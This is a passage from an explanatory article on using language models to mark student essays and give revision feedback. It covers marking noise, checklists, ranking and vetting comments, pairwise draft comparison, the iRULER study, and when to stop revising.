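| Use yes-or-no questions | Marking noise, disagreement between models | Writing and testing the questions, and sometimes hundreds of requests |
| Rank the comments and keep a few | Side effects of editing, endless suggestions | Some sound advice goes unread |
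| Compare the new draft with the old | Replacing a draft with a worse one | At least two requests per round, and no mark |
| Have a person vet the comments | Wrong or unsuitable advice | Staff time and delay |

### Making the marks steadier

Averaging m marks divides the noise by √m. With noise of 3 points, a revision that truly improves the draft by 2 points would lower the score about a third of the time if the assessor marks each draft once, but only 15% of the time if it marks each draft five times and the marks are averaged. At temperature 0, an assessor may give almost the same mark every time, so averaging would help little.

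Averaging also does not remove bias. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that, on more than 750 essays, AI matched the degree class given by human markers only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst work. It probably describes the coursework study by Corsi and colleagues. Averaging more marks from the same models would not correct those misjudgements. Averaging across different models would cancel some of their individual preferences, but not the ones they share.

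Averaging can't correct for a change of model either. A developer can avoid such a change by specifying a dated version of the model, until the provider withdraws it. A student using a chatbot often can't do this. They can instead submit the old and new drafts on the same day, in separate chats with the same prompt, and compare the two marks.

Replacing broad levels with yes-or-no questions also makes the marks more stable. Instead of choosing a level from 1 to 6 for Development, the model answers questions such as "Does every main claim have supporting evidence?", and software turns the answers into a score. With 20 equally weighted questions, one wrong answer changes the score by 5 points out of 100. If six levels cover the same range, an error of one level changes it by 20. *SCALES* (2026) describes a marking system that relies on this "error buffer", since a model that misinterprets one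 question is unlikely to misinterpret every related one.

In *Ask, Don't Judge* (2026), Cho, Chawla and colleagues tested a version called BinEval on summaries and dialogue. It matched or beat established automatic evaluators, and was better at separating borderline texts from clearly flawed ones. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), cites BinEval as an example of improving the evaluator instead of the answer. *CheckEval* (2024) reports that a similar checklist raised the average agreement between evaluating models by 0.45 and reduced the variance of their scores. That should help when the evaluating model changes between drafts, although none of these tests used successive drafts of student essays.

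Splitting the criteria doesn't always make the judgements more accurate. *SESSE* (2026) describes a system that builds its questions from the mistakes of a particular judging model. With capable models, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a single overall judgement, yet one setting needed about 282 requests per example. Changing the judging model requires rebuilding the questions.

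A fixed checklist can at least end the comments, because the assessor has nothing left to request once a draft gets a "yes" on every question. The writer may still damage a quality that no question covers.

### Fewer comments, checked before the student sees them

In the earlier invented example of shrinking gains, the total stopped rising after the second edit, so a student who received only the two most valuable comments would have gotten the whole gain.

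The best evidence for shorter feedback comes from a language model revising its own work. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, Park (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions and write summaries under constraints such as a word limit or required keywords. The model evaluated its answer on each constraint separately, condensed the results into short feedback and revised only the parts that needed it. Park found that rewriting the whole answer often lost parts that were already good.

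GPT-4o-mini chose the revised answer over the original in 65.8% of comparisons. This share fell to 51.4% when the reviser received the full evaluation instead of a summary, and to 48.1% when a single prompt evaluated all the constraints together. Park compared only answers whose evaluation scores had risen, so these figures probably overstate how well revision worked.

Evaluating criteria separately can also lengthen the list of problems, as it did for GPT-4o in Wang and colleagues' study. The two findings are compatible if the assessor checks each criterion separately and the student then sees only the most important results.

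Students need this kind of selection. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* argues that developers have concentrated on generating comments and neglected to help students combine and act on them. Karjus and colleagues sorted students' reactions into categories, including complaints that the AI suggested adding more analysis than the word limit allowed. A useful ranking would therefore consider what the writer would have to cut to make an edit, as well as what the edit adds.

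An AI's own ranking may be poor, however. *REFINE* (Fawzi, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which language models often failed to identify or prioritise the most important problems in students' work. The ranking matters because comments direct attention. In the paper's own classroom study of 39 students, they discussed a part of a proof 89% of the time when the feedback had highlighted it, and 51% when it had not. Some of that difference may arise because the feedback highlighted the parts that students already found hard.

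#### Who should check the comments?

A teacher can remove wrong advice and suggestions that don't suit the assignment. The trial in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* can't show how much this helps, because no group received unchecked AI comments.

The counts published in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) imply that teachers rewrote about a fifth of the AI-generated comments. They sometimes simplified a comment because they disagreed with the AI's assessment or teaching approach. In other cases, they replaced a detailed English comment with a simpler correction in Brazilian Portuguese.

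A second language model can do some of the checking. In Fawzi and colleagues' system, one model writes feedback on a mathematics solution and another judges each part of that feedback, such as the diagnosis or the recommended next step. The first model then rewrites only the parts that failed.

The researchers tried this on 177 student proofs. Feedback from GPT-5 met every criterion by the sixth round of rewriting, and feedback from Qwen3-30B did by the fifth, but feedback from a smaller model still did not meet them all after 20 rounds. In the classroom, they allowed only one round so that students would not have to wait.

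The judging model agreed closely with experts on a sample of 25 pieces of feedback (average kappa 0.95). But the same model both guided the rewriting and judged whether it had succeeded, which can inflate scores. Its agreement with experts was lowest, at 0.77, on whether the recommended next step was correct. A wrong next step is the error most likely to spoil a student's revision, so a teacher with limited time should check the next step first.

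### Comparing two drafts directly

The assessor can also read the old and new drafts together and choose the better one. Then it doesn't matter if the assessor is stricter in one round than in another, and a small edit can't lower the score by a whole level. If the writer discards every draft that loses the comparison, the revision cycle becomes more like the computer search that keeps only improvements.

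No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* contrasts this approach with the usual method, in which a marker matches one piece of writing to a category in a rubric. No More Marking's *The black box of AI assessment* (2026) reports that the AI judges agree with one another more often than human judges do. Daisy Christodoulou, the company's director of education, reviews the largest disagreements between people and AI, and says that most come from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

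However, those judges compare writing by different pupils. Two drafts by one student are usually much more alike, so choosing between them is harder and the judges would probably agree less. Language models can also favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt, which is why Park randomised the order of the answers.

A stricter rule is to accept the new draft only if the assessor prefers it in both orders. Suppose the assessor picks the better draft 80% of the time in each order, and its errors in the two orders are independent. The writer would then accept only 4% of worse drafts, but would also reject 36% of better ones. In practice the errors are likely to be related, because an assessor that prefers polished but vague prose will tend to prefer it in either order.

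A person can make the final comparison. No More Marking says its human judges take 27 to 34 seconds per decision, though a long university essay would take longer. Under the company's recommended mix of AI and human decisions, people still see every piece twice.

Comparing drafts doesn't produce a mark or explain how to improve. It can also be done without a rubric, so the preferred draft may not be the one that would earn the higher mark on the course. The question to the assessor should therefore include the course's rubric.

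### iRULER: explaining the marks

Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, tested whether explanations attached to a rubric help people to revise. GPT-4.1 chooses a level for each criterion, and ordinary software calculates the total:

Overall score = (w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_K s_K) / L

where s_k is the level for criterion k, w_k is its weight as a percentage and L is the number of levels. With weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, and levels of 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, the score is 56. The writer can therefore see how much each criterion contributes.

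The writer can click on the chosen level to see why the essay received it, or on a higher level to see why the essay fell short, and can then ask how to reach that higher level. The system suggests edits in the text, and the writer accepts or rejects each one.

#### The revision experiment

The researchers randomly assigned 48 university students to three groups of 16. One group saw an overall score and a general comment, and another saw the rubric with a mark for each criterion but no explanations. Both of these groups could ask for revisions in a chat. The third group used iRULER.

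Everyone revised short argumentative essays by learners of English, each worth about 60 out of 100 at the start. They revised one essay without AI, then two with their assigned feedback until they were satisfied, and finally another without AI. GPT-4.1 scored the results five times each, both with a general prompt and with the rubric:

| Feedback | Average gain with AI, general prompt | Average gain with AI, rubric | Increase in unaided gain, rubric |
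|---|---|---|---|
| Score and general comment | 16.1 | 16.2 | 4.2 |
| Rubric without explanations | 19.2 | 23.8 | 6.3 |
| iRULER | 26.7 | 30.8 | 9.7 |

The last column compares the students' unaided revisions before and after they used the feedback, and suggests that some of the benefit remained without the AI. For the revisions with AI, iRULER's advantage over the plain rubric was statistically significant with the general prompt but not with the rubric. The group with general comments went through the most rounds and gained the least.

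GPT-4.1 gave the advice, suggested the edits and scored the results, so score inflation is a concern. To check, two English tutors marked 96 of the 192 revised essays without knowing which feedback the writers had received. The weighted kappa between their marks and GPT-4.1's rubric scores was 0.88. Kappa would be lower if GPT-4.1 had consistently scored above the tutors, so it is unlikely to have inflated all its scores by a large amount. But Bai and colleagues did not use the tutors' marks to compare the three groups, so the size of iRULER's advantage still depends on AI scores.

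#### The repeat-scoring check

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 mark each of 640 essays five times at temperature 0. The total varied with a standard deviation of 1.7 points out of 100. By the one-in-40 limit used earlier, noise alone would rarely lower the total by more than about 5 points, so it can't explain average gains of 27 to 31. Agreement with the experts who had marked these essays was lower than in the user study, with a weighted kappa of 0.68 for the total and 0.52 for content.

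Some participants who received general comments complained that neither the comments nor the score changed much after they revised, and one said this made her want to give up. An iRULER user complained instead that the suggested edits kept making the text longer without adding content. Explaining the marks evidently doesn't prevent the conflict between developing a text and keeping it concise.

iRULER also helps people write their own rubrics. In a separate experiment with 36 people, AI scored the rubrics that iRULER users designed at 86 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 and 78 in the other two groups.

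Six more people wrote a rubric, applied it to a text and then refined the rubric. Their average writing score rose by 10.5 points between the first and last versions. Because the rubric had also changed, the rise doesn't measure how much the writing improved. Anyone who changes the rubric between drafts should have the old draft marked again with the new rubric.

### Should the assessor see earlier drafts?

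An assessor could avoid contradicting itself if the prompt included the earlier drafts and comments. But this history can also push its scores too high, as in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, or too low, as in the one by Kapetanovic and colleagues.

One way out is to use separate requests for the score and the comments:

s_t = A_score(y_t, r)

f_t = A_comments(y_t, r, H_t)

where y_t is the current draft, r is the rubric and instructions, and H_t is a record of earlier comments and the changes the student made in response. The first request has no history to distort the score, and the second has enough to avoid asking for a reversal. H_t should leave out earlier scores and old instructions such as "be strict".

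This arrangement doubles the number of requests and requires somebody to keep the record. Nobody seems to have tested it on essays, so the history might make the comments too lenient or too closely tied to old advice.

A check from outside the cycle helps in either case. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that language models improve their outputs reliably only when they have an external signal, such as a program's test results. Essays have no equivalent, so the closest substitute is a reader who has not taken part in the revising.

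### When to stop

A writer who has kept every draft can submit the best one instead of the last. The highest-scoring draft may not be the best, because some of its score may be luck. Suppose an earlier draft is truly 3 points better than the latest and the marking noise is also 3 points. With one mark per draft, the writer would pick the better one 76% of the time, and with five marks per draft, 94% of the time. It therefore makes sense to have the two or three highest-scoring drafts marked again and then to read them.

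Score changes stop being informative once they fall within the noise. GPT-4.1's scores had noise of 1.7 points in the iRULER check, so an unchanged essay would gain more than about 4 points when rescored only 5% of the time. If two rounds in a row each raise the score by less than that, the writer can no longer tell from the scores that the revisions are helping.

Small gains can add up, so the writer should also compare the latest draft with the one from two or three rounds earlier. If an assessor gives most essays marks near the middle of the scale, an improvement that a teacher would clearly notice may barely change the score. A flat score is a reason to stop consulting that assessor, but the essay may still need work.

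A request to undo a change the assessor asked for earlier is another sign to stop, at least for that passage. The assessor may be inconsistent, or two criteria may conflict in that passage. Another round is unlikely to settle either problem. The writer can compare the two versions, keep the better one and ignore further requests to switch.

The last rule is to limit the number of rounds in advance. Park measured how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the revised answers after different numbers of feedback rounds. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, while processing time kept growing, so Park made three the maximum.

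That number may not apply to students. Park's model revised short answers to meet explicit constraints, and the quality comparison included only the runs that succeeded. A student can also read a new source or rethink the argument between rounds, which the model could not do.

The number of rounds also varies between tasks. GPT-5.5's abstracts settled after 2.4 rounds on average, the feedback in *REFINE* took five or six rounds with the stronger models, and average gains on PEER were largest for texts with four revisions.

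Three rounds is a reasonable initial limit when a language model does the revising. For a student, it is probably more useful to ask what has changed since the last round. New evidence or a different argument justifies another assessment, even a fifth. If the student has only reworded sentences in response to the latest comments, another round is less likely to be worthwhile.
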